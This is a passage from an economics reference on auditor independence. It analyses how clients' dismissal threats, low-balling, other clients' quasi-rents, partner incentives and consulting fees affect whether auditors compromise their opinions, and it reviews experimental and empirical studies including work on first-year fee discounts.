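Dye (1991), in *Informationally Motivated Auditor Replacement*, reached a similar result in general form. When the client knows more than its auditor and the accounts reflect only what the auditor knows, the client is more likely to dismiss the auditor if its own information is better or the auditor's is worse. But if the two share the same information and can convey it through the accounts, then under quite general conditions the client never replaces its auditor. A dismissal after a bad opinion is therefore not necessarily evidence of pressure, since an honest company has good reason to leave an auditor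 who is mistaken.

The example has a second stable outcome, in which an auditor can safely ignore threats. Suppose investors assume that any company that leaves its auditor is poor. Leaving would then mean a price of 100 and a cost of 32, so every company stays and investors never see evidence against their assumption. Investors' beliefs about changes of auditor can therefore determine whether a threat is credible, even if K, S and the auditor's fee are the same.

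Van Elten (2018), in *Essays on Experimental Audit Research*, describes the argument that a voluntary change of auditor sends a negative signal to capital markets and casts doubt on the departing auditor's reputation. The market signal makes a client more reluctant to carry out its threat, but the harm to reputation gives the auditor more to lose if it does. It isn't obvious which effect is larger, and the balance probably depends on whether the company is about to sell shares or rarely needs outside money.

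Investors also need to consider what kind of auditor the company has hired. If they knew that the successor gave every new client a clean opinion, its reports would tell them nothing, and a poor company would gain nothing by hiring it. A client therefore benefits from a lenient successor only while investors mistake it for a strict one. Investors may need some caution even when the successor is honest, because hard clients change auditors more often in *An Information-Based Theory of Auditor Switching*.

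### Bargaining power and hidden fees

Dye explains low-balling by its effect on how auditors report, rather than by cost differences between first and repeat audits, as DeAngelo does. Dye's explanation suggests that a client might want its auditor to earn a rent, because the client can then threaten to take it away.

Suppose K and S are both zero, so that any auditor can do the audit for 100 at any time. The client lets auditors know that it will pay a cooperative incumbent 105.45 a year. Incumbency is then worth 60, and auditors will bid the first fee down to 45.45 to get it. At 10 percent interest, the present value of all the client's fees, including the first, is 45.45 + 1,054.55 = 1,100, the same as with a flat fee of 100 a year. The client gains leverage over its auditor at no extra cost, because the auditor has in effect paid for the rent in advance by accepting a lower first fee.

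Under this arrangement, the client could dismiss the auditor at the start of year two and pay a new one 45.45 instead of 105.45. If auditors expected this, they would not bid so low. The client therefore needs a reason to keep its word, such as a fear that frequent changes would make investors suspicious. The costs K and S automatically provide such a reason, which may be why DeAngelo's version has been easier to accept.

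Whether outsiders can see the fees also matters. Investors who knew that an auditor received 105.45 for work that cost 100, and that the client could end the arrangement at will, might place less weight on a clean opinion, which would make the opinion worth less to the client. If only the client and auditor know the terms, investors can only guess the size of the rent. Publishing the fees would only partly help, because outsiders would also need to know what the audit cost the auditor.

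Kanodia and Mukherji (1994) studied how audit fees and auditor turnover develop over time when the client has the bargaining power. In terms of the earlier table, a client that knew its auditor's costs and could dictate the fee would push θ to zero. The auditor would then have nothing to lose, and K + S would not endanger its independence. But a client that does not know the audit's cost cannot set the fee so precisely. If it offers too little, it may lose an incumbent that would have been cheaper to keep. The incumbent is therefore likely to retain some rent, as in the tender with an informed incumbent in the previous section.

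Real clients probably fall between these extremes. A large company that several audit firms want can bargain hard, while one with complicated operations and few suitable auditors may have to accept the incumbent's fee. The second company's auditor would then earn the larger rent. But that company also has less chance of finding a replacement that would agree with it, so a high rent does not necessarily come with a credible threat to switch.

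Outsiders see little of this bargaining. A US public company that changes auditors has to announce the change and disclose recent disagreements with the departing auditor. If the auditor gives in, the company has no change to announce, and the disagreement can stay private. Researchers who count auditor changes therefore include threats that failed but miss those that worked.

### Laboratory tests

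An experimenter can observe both what an auditor finds and what it reports, which is almost impossible in real audits. The experimenter can also set what a dismissal costs each side. Most participants in these studies are students playing for modest sums, so the results are better evidence about incentives than about how often professional auditors misreport.

Schatzberg and Sevcik's sixteen laboratory markets, described in the previous section, had no built-in cost of changing auditors. Auditors differed in cost and quality, and an incumbent and its client knew more than outsiders about how these would vary in future. These conditions were enough to produce the low-balling and the selective misreporting. Threats can therefore matter even where K and S are very small, provided the incumbent relationship is valuable for some other reason.

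Low bids can also harm an audit without making the auditor less independent. In *The presence and effect of the winner's curse* (2019), auditors bid for work without being sure what it would cost. Auditors in a simple market learned from experience to avoid the winner's curse, but a more complicated setting hindered this learning. Auditors in that setting reduced their effort after winning at a loss. This can happen even if the client never threatens to leave. A client that changes auditors to get a lower fee may therefore get a less careful audit.

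In *An Experimental Investigation of Retention and Rotation Requirements*, Dopuch, King and Schwartz (2001) compared four sets of rules on how long managers and auditors stay together. One imposed no requirement, one required managers to retain their auditors for a time, one required them to change auditors periodically, and one combined both requirements.

Van Elten describes two of these treatments. In the version without requirements, pairs of students played 25 rounds as manager and auditor. The auditor privately learned whether the manager's investment had high or low profitability and then issued a report. The manager benefited from a report of high profits. An auditor who reported high profits was sure of reappointment, but one who reported low profits could be dismissed and would then earn nothing for at least one round. Auditors paid a fine if their reports contradicted their private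 information. In the version with compulsory changes, no pair could stay together for more than four rounds, so an auditor in the fourth round with the same manager had no reappointment to protect.

Auditors were less willing to issue biased reports under both sets of rules that forced managers to change auditors periodically. The theory of quasi-rents predicts this, because a shorter relationship leaves less future income for the manager to take away. But the experiment does not show that managers had to make threats. Many kept the same auditor for several periods when the rules allowed it, and these longer relationships produced more favourable reports and led managers to invest more. The auditors and managers may have settled into an exchange of favours, which would be harder to detect than open pressure and might be just as bad for outside investors.

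Van Elten points out that in this experiment the auditor reported only to the manager, not to an outside investor. Auditors might have told the truth only to avoid the fine. This is a fair criticism if independence means concern for the people who rely on the report. It matters less under DeAngelo's definition, which does not depend on motives.

In a 2009 experiment by Wang and Tuttle, an auditor and a client negotiated by typed message over the value of an asset, and neither knew its true value. The client earned more from a higher agreed value. The auditor received a fixed fee but lost some of it if the agreed value turned out to be too high. If they failed to agree, the auditor moved to the next available client and risked a round without pay. Pairs that kept agreeing could stay together for all 20 rounds in one treatment, but for no more than three in the other. Auditors cooperated less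 with their clients when they knew they would soon have to leave.

Although each round had one more auditor than clients, which should have made dismissal costly, van Elten notes that almost no auditor stayed unemployed for more than one round. An auditor that expects to find equally good work soon has little to fear from losing a client, so the treatment without compulsory changes may have put only weak pressure on auditors. If so, the experiment probably understates how strongly an auditor would respond to having a large rent at stake. The experiment also varied several things at once, including the demand for auditors, so it is unclear how much of the result comes from lost future income.

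Two studies with professional auditors come closer to separating the size of the loss from the chance of incurring it. According to van Elten, Chang and Hwang (2003) gave auditors a written case in which the client wanted to use an aggressive accounting treatment. The client was financially important to the auditor and the local office in one version and of minor importance in the other. In this rough test of Q, auditors were more likely to compromise when the client was important.

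Hatfield, Agoglia and Sanchez (2008) tested something closer to h. They gave auditors a list of eight discrepancies in a client's accounts, four of them material, before a negotiation with a computer-simulated client. Some auditors read that the client had publicly invited bids for next year's audit, while the others had no reason to expect a change. Those who read about the bidding planned to raise fewer discrepancies with the client's management.

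The tender gave the auditors reason to think that they might lose the client, and they dropped some of the issues before the negotiation began, although the client had not demanded a favourable report. A client can therefore influence an audit without threatening to leave, and a rule against explicit threats would not cover this. Van Elten cautions that auditors responding to a hypothetical case may choose whatever answer seems most appropriate, and that written cases can have weak effects or suggest to participants what the researcher expects. The first problem would tend to hide misconduct, which makes the results somewhat more striking.

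In Van Elten's experiment, 240 students in 16 sessions played a game with an investor, a manager and an auditor. The investor chose how much to invest, and the manager proposed how much to return. The auditor, who had some private information about the investment's success, could then send the manager a message. The manager made a final offer, which the auditor approved or rejected. Some auditors stayed with the same manager for several rounds, and others had to switch managers. Van Elten also varied how much power the auditor had over the manager.

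In the experiment, auditors who stayed longer formed closer relationships with their managers, yet they were more willing to reject a bad offer and served the investor better. This advantage disappeared when the auditor had too little power. The result conflicts with the common fear that familiarity makes auditors lenient. It does not contradict DeAngelo's argument, because the experiment varied the length of the relationship and the auditor's power, not the income the auditor would lose if dismissed. A long relationship may help only auditors that are able to refuse their clients.

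## How large the rent must be to change an opinion

An auditor facing a credible threat must still weigh the income it might save against what it would lose if a false report came to light. It could lose this client and some of its other clients, and could face damages or penalties from courts and regulators. Comparing the two amounts gives a threshold that the rent must exceed before the auditor gains financially from compromising. The threshold derived here is this reference's own simplification, not a published result.

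### The threshold

Suppose an auditor has found a material error and the client wants a clean opinion anyway. If the auditor reports the error, it loses the client with probability h, the dismissal threat, which depends on the conditions in the previous section. With a value of incumbency of Q, an honest auditor expects to keep

(1 − h)Q.

If the auditor signs the clean opinion, it keeps the client unless the compromise comes to light, which happens with probability d. Exposure costs it the client, a legal and professional penalty of L, and quasi-rents from other clients worth B. A compromised auditor therefore expects

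(1 − d)Q − d(L + B).

Compromise pays when it leaves the auditor with more than honesty would, which means

(h − d)Q > d(L + B).

If h is greater than d, dividing both sides by h − d gives

Q > d(L + B)/(h − d).

If h is no greater than d, the auditor never gains by compromising, however large the rent, because compromising would be at least as likely as honesty to lose the client and would risk the other losses as well.

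In the running example, the rent Q is 60, in thousands of dollars. Let h be 0.5, d be 0.05 and L be 400. The auditor has twenty other clients, each also worth 60, and exposure would cost it a tenth of those rents, so B is 120. The threshold is 0.05 × 520/0.45 = 57.8. The rent of 60 is slightly above this, so the auditor does slightly better by compromising. With forty other clients, B is 240 and the threshold rises to 71.1, so the auditor does better by being honest.

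| Other clients | Penalty (L) | Bond (B) | Threshold for Q | Expected value of honesty | Expected value of compromise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 30 | 57 |
| 0 | 400 | 0 | 44.4 | 30 | 37 |
| 20 | 400 | 120 | 57.8 | 30 | 31 |
| 40 | 400 | 240 | 71.1 | 30 | 25 |

If L and B are both zero, any positive rent is enough.

These results are sensitive to small changes in the inputs. For the auditor with twenty other clients, raising the chance of exposure, d, from 5 percent to 5.2 percent would make honesty the better choice. Nobody can estimate d that accurately, so the formula is more useful for seeing which way a change pushes an auditor than for predicting what a particular auditor will do.

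The formula also leaves out conscience and professional norms, among other things. Many auditors would presumably refuse to sign an opinion they knew to be false, however much they stood to gain. Even mild reluctance can matter, because the auditor feels it whether or not anyone finds out. In the example, discomfort that the auditor would pay 1 to avoid is as strong a deterrent as an extra legal penalty of 20.

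Lawsuits may arrive years after the opinion, which reduces the present value of the penalty. But an auditor that hides an error this year may have to hide it again next year, and the risk of exposure accumulates. If the chance of exposure is 5 percent each year, it is about 23 percent over five years. An honest auditor may also be able to keep the client by cutting its fee, as the previous section showed, and would then lose less rent than the formula implies.

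### The chance and cost of exposure

A misstatement can be discovered without anyone proving that the auditor knew about it. Kedia, Khan and Rajgopal (2018) found that the SEC charged the auditor in only 93 of 533 cases of misreporting (17 percent) and was significantly less likely to charge one of the largest audit firms. They caution that auditors are unlikely to be complicit in every case and that large firms may do better audits. Still, d should measure the chance that the auditor's own part is discovered, which could be well below the chance that investors learn the accounts were wrong.

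Auditors also seldom reveal large accounting frauds. Of the 84 scandals listed in Ehrmann and Prinz's *The auditing game* (2023), regulators revealed about half, investors, whistleblowers and the media together revealed about a quarter, and auditors reported only about 11 percent. The list probably understates what auditors achieve, because an error never becomes a scandal if the auditor gets the client to correct it. But if an auditor stays silent, someone else has to find the problem. Ehrmann and Prinz argue that this has become harder as companies' value has shifted from plants and stock, which an outsider can count, to intangible assets such as software and brands.

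The penalty can be large. According to Antle and colleagues, the six largest US audit firms spent more than $1 billion on judgments, settlements and legal defence in 1993. Litigation losses also contributed to the 1990 bankruptcy of Laventhol & Horwath, once the seventh-largest firm. But most of these costs had little to do with independence, and an auditor that had honestly missed an error might have faced the same lawsuit. Only the additional penalty for knowing about the error deters compromise.

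More recently, auditors have had less to fear from US shareholders. In *The Changing Landscape of Auditors' Liability* (2020), Honigsberg, Rajgopal and Srinivasan studied shareholder suits since the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995. They found that the number of suits a year fell, courts dismissed more of them, and settlements declined in the later years. Better auditing could not explain the whole decline, so they considered whether Supreme Court decisions had made auditors harder to sue. In the example, if L fell from 400 to 250, the threshold for the auditor with forty other clients would drop from 71.1 to 54.4, and the auditor would gain by compromising.

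Simunic and Stein think calculations like these matter little when the auditor knows the accounts are wrong. Failing to report a known material error is fraud, and an auditor who commits it risks prison and the loss of the licence to practise. They argue that these penalties probably outweigh any concern about rents, so deliberate misreporting should be about equally likely at every audit firm. The example partly supports this, because even an auditor with no other clients would be honest if L were above 540, or nine times the rent, and most people would surely give up far more than that to stay out of prison.

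But many disputes are about judgement, such as how much of a doubtful debt a company will recover. An auditor who gives way on one of these can later defend the client's view as reasonable, which lowers both the chance of exposure and the penalty. Suppose d is 1 percent and L is 100. The threshold for the auditor with forty other clients is then only 0.01 × 340/0.49 = 6.9, so a rent of 60 is more than enough. Quasi-rents are therefore much more likely to affect disputes over estimates than to lead an auditor to sign a plain falsehood.

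Making the penalty as large as possible is not an obvious solution either. In *Audit Quality* (2000), Arruñada draws on a distinction between hard information, which an auditor can prove in court, and soft information, which it can observe but not prove. An auditor may know from experience that a company's managers are capable and will probably get through a bad year. If the law punishes every opinion that turns out badly, the auditor will ignore this knowledge and rely only on what it could defend in court. Its reports might then be independent but less informative. Arruñada thinks markets can partly correct for laws that are too lenient, by penalising auditors with poor reputations, but that nothing corrects for laws that are too strict. This seems too optimistic when investors never learn that the auditor gave way.

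### Other clients as a bond

Small audit firms in the 1970s complained that banks and investors favoured larger ones for no good reason, since every firm did much the same work. DeAngelo replied in *Auditor size and audit quality* (1981) that large firms had more to lose. An auditor that compromises its opinion to keep one client risks the quasi-rents it earns from all the others. These rents act like a bond, money that someone deposits and loses if they break a promise. All else equal, a firm with more clients has a larger bond, so DeAngelo treated an audit firm's size as a sign of its quality.

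The argument means that quasi-rents have two opposite effects. The rent from the client in dispute tempts the auditor to give way, and the rents from its other clients discourage it. To see which effect is larger, suppose that the auditor has n other clients, each worth the same Q, and that exposure would cost it a fraction f of their rents. Then B = nfQ, and compromise pays if

Q(h − d − dnf) > dL.

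When n is large enough, the bracket becomes zero or negative, and compromise is unprofitable at any value of Q, even without a legal penalty. With h at 0.5, d at 0.05 and f at 0.1, this happens once the auditor has 90 other clients. Below 90, higher rents from every client make compromise more attractive. The auditor with 40 other clients prefers honesty when each client is worth 60, but would gain 10 by compromising if each were worth 120.

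Simunic and Stein object that DeAngelo made the extreme assumption that an auditor caught cheating loses all its other clients, which means f is 1. This assumption lowers the critical number in the example from 90 other clients to 9. They argue that clients might not leave after a single scandal because one failure reveals little about a firm's standards. Audits rely on samples, so every audit firm will sometimes miss an error and lose a lawsuit. Only an unusually high rate of failures would suggest that a firm's standards had slipped.

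The evidence on how many clients leave a criticized auditor is mixed. In *The Market for Liars* (2003), McLennan and Park review two British studies. Firth (1990) found that auditors lost clients after criticism from the UK Department of Trade and charged new clients less, though existing clients' fees did not fall. Lennox (1999) found no drop in demand for auditors after criticism in the financial press. EY failed to uncover the fraud at Wirecard, a German payments company that collapsed in 2020, yet Ehrmann and Prinz note that EY gained important audit clients in 2021. Arthur Andersen lost so many clients after the collapse of Enron, an energy company it audited, that the firm did not survive.

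McLennan and Park suggest that ordinary criticism may do little harm, while an occasional decisive event destroys a firm's reputation. An average loss of a tenth could therefore mean that nine scandals do no harm and one destroys the firm. A firm that cares only about its average income would treat this the same as losing a tenth in every scandal. Partners who could not bear to lose the firm would probably be more cautious than the formula suggests, and partners who thought they could never lose it would be less cautious.

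Arruñada explains why an auditor's other clients care about its independence. A healthy company pays for an audit to prove its health, and that proof loses value if the auditor turns out to have lied for another client, much as a badly run restaurant harms others in the same chain. The other clients would lose some of what they invested in teaching the auditor about their business if they left, but they can stay and demand a lower fee. A troubled company instead wants a dependent auditor that everyone else believes to be independent. Arruñada concludes that independence involves a conflict between an auditor's clients as much as one between the auditor and investors.

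Arruñada considers diversified income more important than firm size. Large audit firms tend to have large clients, so a big firm may still rely heavily on one of them. His *The Provision of Non-Audit Services by Auditors* (1999) notes that some countries capped the share of an audit firm's income that could come from one client. The UK and Ireland set the limit at 10 percent for listed clients, while Germany allowed 50 percent, measured over five years. He would rather have firms publish how concentrated their income is and let clients and investors judge. One fixed limit would be too strict for some auditors and too loose for others, since an auditor with few clients might offer other safeguards, such as more capital to pay damages.

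A merger between audit firms can test the bond argument more directly than a comparison of large and small firms, which may also differ in skill. In the example, merging two firms that each have twenty other clients would raise the threshold from about 58 to about 72. In *Aggregate quasi rents and auditor independence* (2011), Chan and Wu studied audit firm mergers in China, where they could separate the size of the rents at stake from auditors' competence and brand names. Auditors became more willing to issue modified opinions (any opinion other than the standard clean one) only after mergers that put more quasi-rents at risk. The increase was also greater where the amount at risk had grown more. This is good evidence that the bond can work, although firms in other countries may have faced different penalties and chances of exposure.

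McLennan and Park doubt that existing clients' rents can explain why the largest firms are more trustworthy. In their model, some auditors start with a reputation for honesty and others have none. A client in bad condition can offer its auditor a bribe to hide the fact. If the client later fails, an investigation reveals the truth and the auditor has to leave the industry. The smallest bribe that a reputable auditor would accept is

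the chance of exposure × the present value of its future fees.

If a client in bad condition fails 40 percent of the time and the auditor's future fees are worth 100, it takes a bribe of at least 40 to sway the auditor. (Audits cost nothing to perform in this model, so the fees are all profit.) If competition from other reputable auditors cut the value of those fees to 50, a bribe of 20 would be enough. Reputation therefore keeps auditors honest only while something limits the number of reputable auditors. Once their share of the market grows beyond a certain point, they accept bribes too.

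McLennan and Park add that if anyone could become a reputable auditor and all auditors charged the same, the healthiest clients of disreputable auditors would switch so that lenders no longer grouped them with weaker companies. The healthiest remaining clients would then do the same, until the disreputable auditors had no clients left. Since small audit firms still exist, DeAngelo's bond cannot be the only difference between them and large firms. But free entry does not remove the bond, because in her model competition lowers the first fee and leaves the quasi-rents of later years in place. McLennan and Park's criticism is stronger against her account of the market than against her account of an individual auditor's choice.

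The bond argument is also weaker if honesty drives clients away. US law requires auditors to point out serious weaknesses in a company's internal controls, the procedures that keep its records reliable. Quartz's *Accounting firms lose work when they hold clients accountable* describes a study by Elizabeth Cowle and Stephen Rowe of 358 US audit firms over 13 years. For each weakness an auditor reported, its client growth fell by an average of 2.2 percent, and the auditors' revenue grew 8 percent less than that of competitors that reported none. If honesty towards one client cost the auditor with forty other clients more than 5 in lost business elsewhere, compromise would pay after all. But companies with poor controls may have avoided strict auditors, in which case the lost growth came mostly from clients those auditors would miss least.

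### When low-balling can support independence

A rent from one client can itself deter an auditor from compromising, if the person who decides on reappointment wants an honest report. In *Low balling, legal liability and auditor independence* (1998), Lee and Gu model a company whose manager may pay the auditor to mislead the owner. They show that low-balling combined with legal liability is an efficient way to prevent this, and that low-balling can partly replace liability. Low-balling also has lower transaction costs than a flat fee and can make the auditor more independent.

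The following example is simpler than their model but shows how the effect can arise. Suppose the owner alone decides whether to keep the auditor, and dismisses it only after discovering that it lied. An honest auditor then keeps the whole of Q. An auditor that takes a side payment from the manager loses Q, L and B if the owner finds out, so it will refuse any payment smaller than

d(Q + L + B).

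With d at 0.05, L at 400 and no other clients, the auditor refuses any offer below 20 if its rent is zero and any offer below 23 if its rent is 60. An extra 60 of rent deters it exactly as much as an extra 60 of legal penalty. As in Dye's theory, low-balling lets the owner provide this rent without paying more over the whole relationship.

Lee and Gu's result is consistent with DeAngelo's argument about dependence because the two apply to different clients. Managers who control reappointment can threaten to take the rent away, but if owners control it and can detect a false report, the same rent gives the auditor a reason to resist the managers. Real audit committees probably fall between these cases, since they represent the owners but get much of their information from managers. Owners may also want a flattering report themselves, for example if they are about to sell their shares, and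 then a rent they control would not protect lenders or new investors.

In Dye's theory, a rent from a single client makes outsiders trust the auditor less. Arruñada argues that an auditor with many clients might be more independent because of its rents, so low-balling could raise its actual independence to the level that outsiders already expect.

### Large clients in local offices

A client that is insignificant to an international audit firm can still be very important to the office that audits it. In Reynolds and Francis's sample of 6,747 US companies, each Big Five firm's largest client accounted for less than 0.2 percent of the total sales of the companies that firm audited. But the audit work was divided among 499 local offices, which had an average of 13.5 listed clients each, and some had only one. These offices negotiated with the clients, ran the audits and signed the reports. An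 office that lost a large client might have to dismiss staff and pay its partners less.

A large client also exposes the auditor to greater losses if something goes wrong. Reynolds and Francis note that a lawsuit over a 10 percent fall in General Motors' value would have been for more than any Big Five firm's yearly worldwide revenue. In the running example, a client a hundred times larger might generate ten times the rent, or 600, but a hundred times the damages, or 40,000. With twenty other clients as before, the rent needed for the auditor to compromise would rise to about 4,458, far above 600, so the auditor would be much more careful with this client than with a small one. Whether offices are more lenient or stricter with their large clients is therefore an empirical question.

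Reynolds and Francis measured a client's importance by dividing the logarithm of its sales by the sum of the logarithms for all the audit office's listed clients. They used sales because audit fees were not available, and took logarithms because these track fees well. Their first test covered the 2,439 companies with losses or negative cash flow, and controlled for size, bankruptcy risk, recent losses, debt and previous opinions. More important clients were more likely to receive a going-concern report. The estimated coefficient was 1.18, with a p-value of 0.06, meaning that a result at least this strong would arise about 6 percent of the time if importance had no effect. If a company with the average 9.2 percent chance of receiving such a report accounted for ten percentage points more of the office's total log sales, its chance would rise to about 10.2 percent.

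Their second test concerned accruals, the part of reported profit that does not yet correspond to cash, such as sales on credit or an allowance for bad debts. Managers can move profit between years by changing these estimates. Reynolds and Francis estimated how large each company's accruals should have been, given its industry, change in revenue, and property and equipment. They called the remainder discretionary, since managers have more choice over it. Across 4,952 companies, the size of discretionary accruals, whether positive or negative, averaged 8.7 percent of assets. When a client's importance was ten percentage points higher, its discretionary accruals were about 0.4 percentage points smaller, and this time the result was very unlikely to be due to chance. Important clients made smaller adjustments both upward and downward, so they appear to have had less freedom to inflate profits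 or to hide them for later.

Neither test showed any sign of leniency towards important clients, and the effects were small. But the use of logarithms weakens this evidence. If an office has one client with $1 billion in sales and ten with $10 million each, the large client has 91 percent of the sales but a measured importance of only 13 percent. If fees rose with the square root of sales, it would provide half the office's fees. Because logarithms flatten these differences, a client's measured importance depends mainly on how many other listed clients its office has. The study may therefore have compared small offices with large ones more than it compared large clients with small ones. Reynolds and Francis got similar results after leaving out offices with fewer than three clients or with a hundred or more, but the problem remains for the offices in between.

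They also assumed that offices report honestly on their less important clients. If an office gave way equally to every client, their method would not detect it.

In *Three Essays in Audit Quality* (2011), Zhang found that outside the four largest audit firms, auditors that relied more on a client's fees allowed it larger abnormal accruals before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, but not afterwards. Zhang found no such effect at the four largest firms in either period. The Act followed the Enron scandal and exposed auditors to more litigation and professional sanctions. These results fit the threshold well, since smaller firms have smaller bonds and a higher L should deter them. But much else changed for auditors after Enron, so the comparison over time cannot show that the penalties caused the change.

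Zhang found no link between fee dependence and going-concern opinions, before or after the Act. An auditor that fails to warn of a bankruptcy will probably be sued, while one that accepts a generous estimate within the accounting rules may face no penalty. Unbiased going-concern opinions are therefore weak evidence about how auditors handle less visible disputes.

### What the partner has to lose

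The partner who runs the audit may have different interests from the firm. Reynolds and Francis point out that an office keeps most of the benefit of retaining a client, while a scandal damages the whole firm. A partner could therefore gain from a compromise that harms the firm.

Take the audit firm with forty other clients, which does better by being honest. Suppose it has fifty partners and that the partner in charge of the disputed audit receives 10 percent of its rent, or 6. If the firm's other losses came to 640, this partner would bear a fiftieth of them, or 12.8. By reporting honestly, the partner expects to keep 3. By compromising, the partner expects

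0.95 × 6 − 0.05 × 12.8 = 5.06,

less 5 percent of any personal penalty. Compromise pays for the partner unless that penalty is worth more than about 41, or $41,000.

If all fifty partners shared the firm's profits equally, this conflict would disappear, because each partner's share of the gain would equal their share of the loss. Reynolds and Francis report that the large firms spread profits across offices for this reason and set firm-wide rules about which clients an office could accept. Arruñada adds that firms have partners from one region inspect work done in another. Equal shares can weaken a partner's incentive to find and serve clients, so a firm may not want to remove the conflict entirely.

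Ehrmann and Prinz think the conflict explains why reputation has not prevented accounting scandals. One client may be a local partner's whole business. They also argue that partners risk less than they used to. Most large audit firms have become limited liability entities, so a partner no longer pays for a colleague's negligence out of personal savings. After Arthur Andersen collapsed, three of the four remaining large firms hired most of its partners and employees, and the smaller Grant Thornton took on 60 partners and 500 staff. Experienced auditors were scarce, and the scandal did not seem to harm their careers.

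That last example is weaker evidence than it seems, because most people at Andersen had never worked on Enron's audit and other firms had little reason to hold it against them. The threshold depends on what happened to the few who approved Enron's accounts. As Simunic and Stein's objection implies, a partner who faces prison or the loss of a licence has far more than $41,000 at stake, if someone can prove that the partner knew the accounts were wrong.

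Partners can make such proof difficult by not looking too closely. Ehrmann and Prinz call this shallow auditing. The work appears sound, but the auditor avoids checks that might reveal a serious problem and lose it the client. EY maintained that Wirecard's managers had deceived it. The head of a special investigation by KPMG, another large audit firm, told a German parliamentary committee that his team had used standard procedures, such as obtaining confirmations from third parties. Ehrmann and Prinz take this as evidence that EY's audit had been shallow, although a team that already suspects fraud has a better idea of where to look. In DeAngelo's terms, such an auditor fails at discovery, so it could still report every breach it finds. Her definition of independence therefore misses one way a threatened auditor can protect its income.

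### Consulting income

Many auditors also sell tax advice, consulting and other services to the companies they audit. If a client would stop buying these services after an audit dispute, the income from them minus their avoidable cost adds to Q. Suppose the auditor in the running example also earns 2 a year from consulting for the client. At 10 percent interest this is worth 22 today, so Q rises from 60 to 82. The auditor with forty other clients compromises only if the rent exceeds 71.1, so the consulting work changes its choice.

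Consulting can also strengthen the bond. If all forty of the other clients bought the same services, B would rise to 328 and the threshold to 80.9, so compromise would be barely worthwhile. With a hundred other clients, compromise would be unprofitable even without consulting, and selling consulting to all of them would slightly strengthen the auditor's incentive to stay honest. Arruñada defends letting auditors sell consulting on these grounds. He accepts that it makes an auditor depend more on its clients as a group, but argues that it makes a sufficiently diversified auditor more independent of each one. The calculation supports him only if the auditor has more than the critical number of clients and its consulting income is spread evenly among them. An auditor that earns large consulting fees from a few companies has a larger Q for those clients but hardly any more to lose from the others.

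Arruñada also explains why these services are likely to produce quasi-rents. An auditor that has studied a company's internal controls already knows most of what it needs to advise on improving them, so it can do this work more cheaply than an outside consultant. He thinks this advantage has become less important at large firms, where separate teams usually provide each service. The remaining benefits come more from the firm's reputation and worldwide network, which it keeps if one client leaves.

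Antle and colleagues report that the Big Six earned more than $9 billion from services other than auditing in 1996, compared with about $6 billion from audits. Consulting brought in $5.6 billion of the non-audit revenue and accounted for all the firms' real growth since 1990. But only about $1 billion of the consulting revenue came from public companies that the firms also audited. The rest came from clients that had no public-company audit opinion to influence. Even the $1 billion overstates what those companies could threaten to take away, because it is revenue rather than quasi-rent.

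Antle and colleagues found no evidence that these services harmed independence. One insurance broker had tracked 610 claims against the Big Six, and at most three included an allegation of such harm. Insurers also did not charge the firms more for selling these services. Arruñada notes that claims against the Big Six fell by half between 1990 and 1996 while their fees for these services doubled. These figures are less persuasive because claims are not a good measure of compromised independence. A plaintiff can win by showing that an audit was careless, without proving why, and a compromise that nobody discovers leads to no claim.

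In September 2000, while the SEC was considering a ban on consulting for audit clients, Francis sent it the paper he had written with Reynolds. He argued that if auditors were not lenient with clients that paid large audit fees, there was little reason to expect consulting fees to make them lenient. He acknowledged that the study was not about consulting. Clients may find consulting fees easier to use as a threat than audit fees. To take away the audit fee, a US public company must change auditors and announce the change, but it can cut back on consulting gradually, without telling anyone why, and keep the same auditor.

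## Measurements of incumbents' rents in financial auditing

To measure an incumbent's rent directly, an outsider would need to know the fee and the audit firm's cost for every year of the relationship. The cost records would also have to separate the hours spent learning about the client from the hours that recur every year. Audit firms keep such records but rarely release them, so most researchers have to infer the rent from fees, which US companies publish under a rule that the SEC adopted in 2000.

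The bargaining formula shows how far fees alone can take them. A client that leaves its auditor bears an extra cost of F1 + S − F, which equals K + S − Q. Removing S from both sides and rearranging gives

Q = K + (F − F1).

The value of incumbency is therefore the start-up cost, K, plus any first-year discount or minus any first-year premium. As long as rivals bid their profits down to zero, this holds however the client and the incumbent divide the savings from staying together. In the running example, K is 40 and the discount is 20, so the value is 60. Published fees show the discount, but estimating K requires other evidence.

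### Whether new auditors charge less

Dozens of studies have found that companies pay less for an audit in the year they change auditors. Barua and colleagues reviewed 34 US studies from 2011 to 2018, and 27 of them reported a statistically significant discount.

They trace this discount to a gap in what companies must disclose. A US company's yearly audit fee includes the auditor's reviews of its quarterly accounts. If a company with a December year-end changes auditors in September, the old auditor has already reviewed the first two quarters and may have tested some internal controls. The new auditor reviews the third quarter and does the year-end audit. The SEC requires the company to publish only the new auditor's fee, which covers part of a year's work, and researchers compare it with what other companies pay for a full year.

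Barua and colleagues asked the researchers how they had measured fees and got usable answers for 31 of the studies. Of the 27 studies that used only one auditor's fee, 23 showed a significant discount. In the other four, the researchers had added the two auditors' fees together where companies disclosed both. Only two of these showed a discount, and one showed higher fees in the year of the change.

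Barua and colleagues' sample covered 46,970 company-years from 2004 to 2015, including 3,102 first-year audits. Only 17 percent of the auditor changes happened in the first quarter of the company's year, and 62 percent of the companies that changed auditors disclosed only the new auditor's fee. A real discount would not depend heavily on which fee the researcher uses, but their estimate was about 45 percent when they used the old auditor's part-year fee wherever they had it, and about 2 percent when they added the two auditors' fees wherever they could.

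The discount disappeared when Barua and colleagues compared fees for a full year. Among the 1,179 companies that disclosed both the old and new auditors' fees, the combined fee was about 6.5 percent higher than normal, probably because the new auditor had to repeat some of the old one's work. In the new auditor's first full year, the fee was almost exactly what similar companies paid. They also used the date of each appointment to estimate what the new auditor would have charged for the whole year of the change, and this estimate was about 15 percent above normal.

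The 15 percent figure is much less reliable than the other two results. It applies to an auditor appointed on the first day of the year, but most appointments came much later, so the figure depends on Barua and colleagues' assumption that the fee falls with the logarithm of the number of days elapsed. Under that assumption, their estimates imply that the premium disappears by the ninth day, when hardly any of the year's work is done. The estimate is also imprecise, because a premium this large would appear about 9 percent of the time even if no premium existed.

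Clients threaten auditors with dismissal, so the 2,294 changes in which the company dismissed its auditor are more relevant here than the 808 in which the auditor resigned. In the year of the change, the combined fee was about 4.6 percent above normal after a dismissal, compared with 13 percent after a resignation. In the first full year after a dismissal, the fee was only about 2 percent below normal, which is the closest the corrected US data come to showing a discount.

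The discount in DeAngelo's model equals S, so the absence of a discount suggests that S is small. K could still have any value, because start-up costs alone produce a flat fee. A premium in the year of the change would mean that new auditors bill some of their start-up work immediately, leaving less to recover later. For example, if K is 40 and the first fee is 10 higher than later ones, Q is 30.

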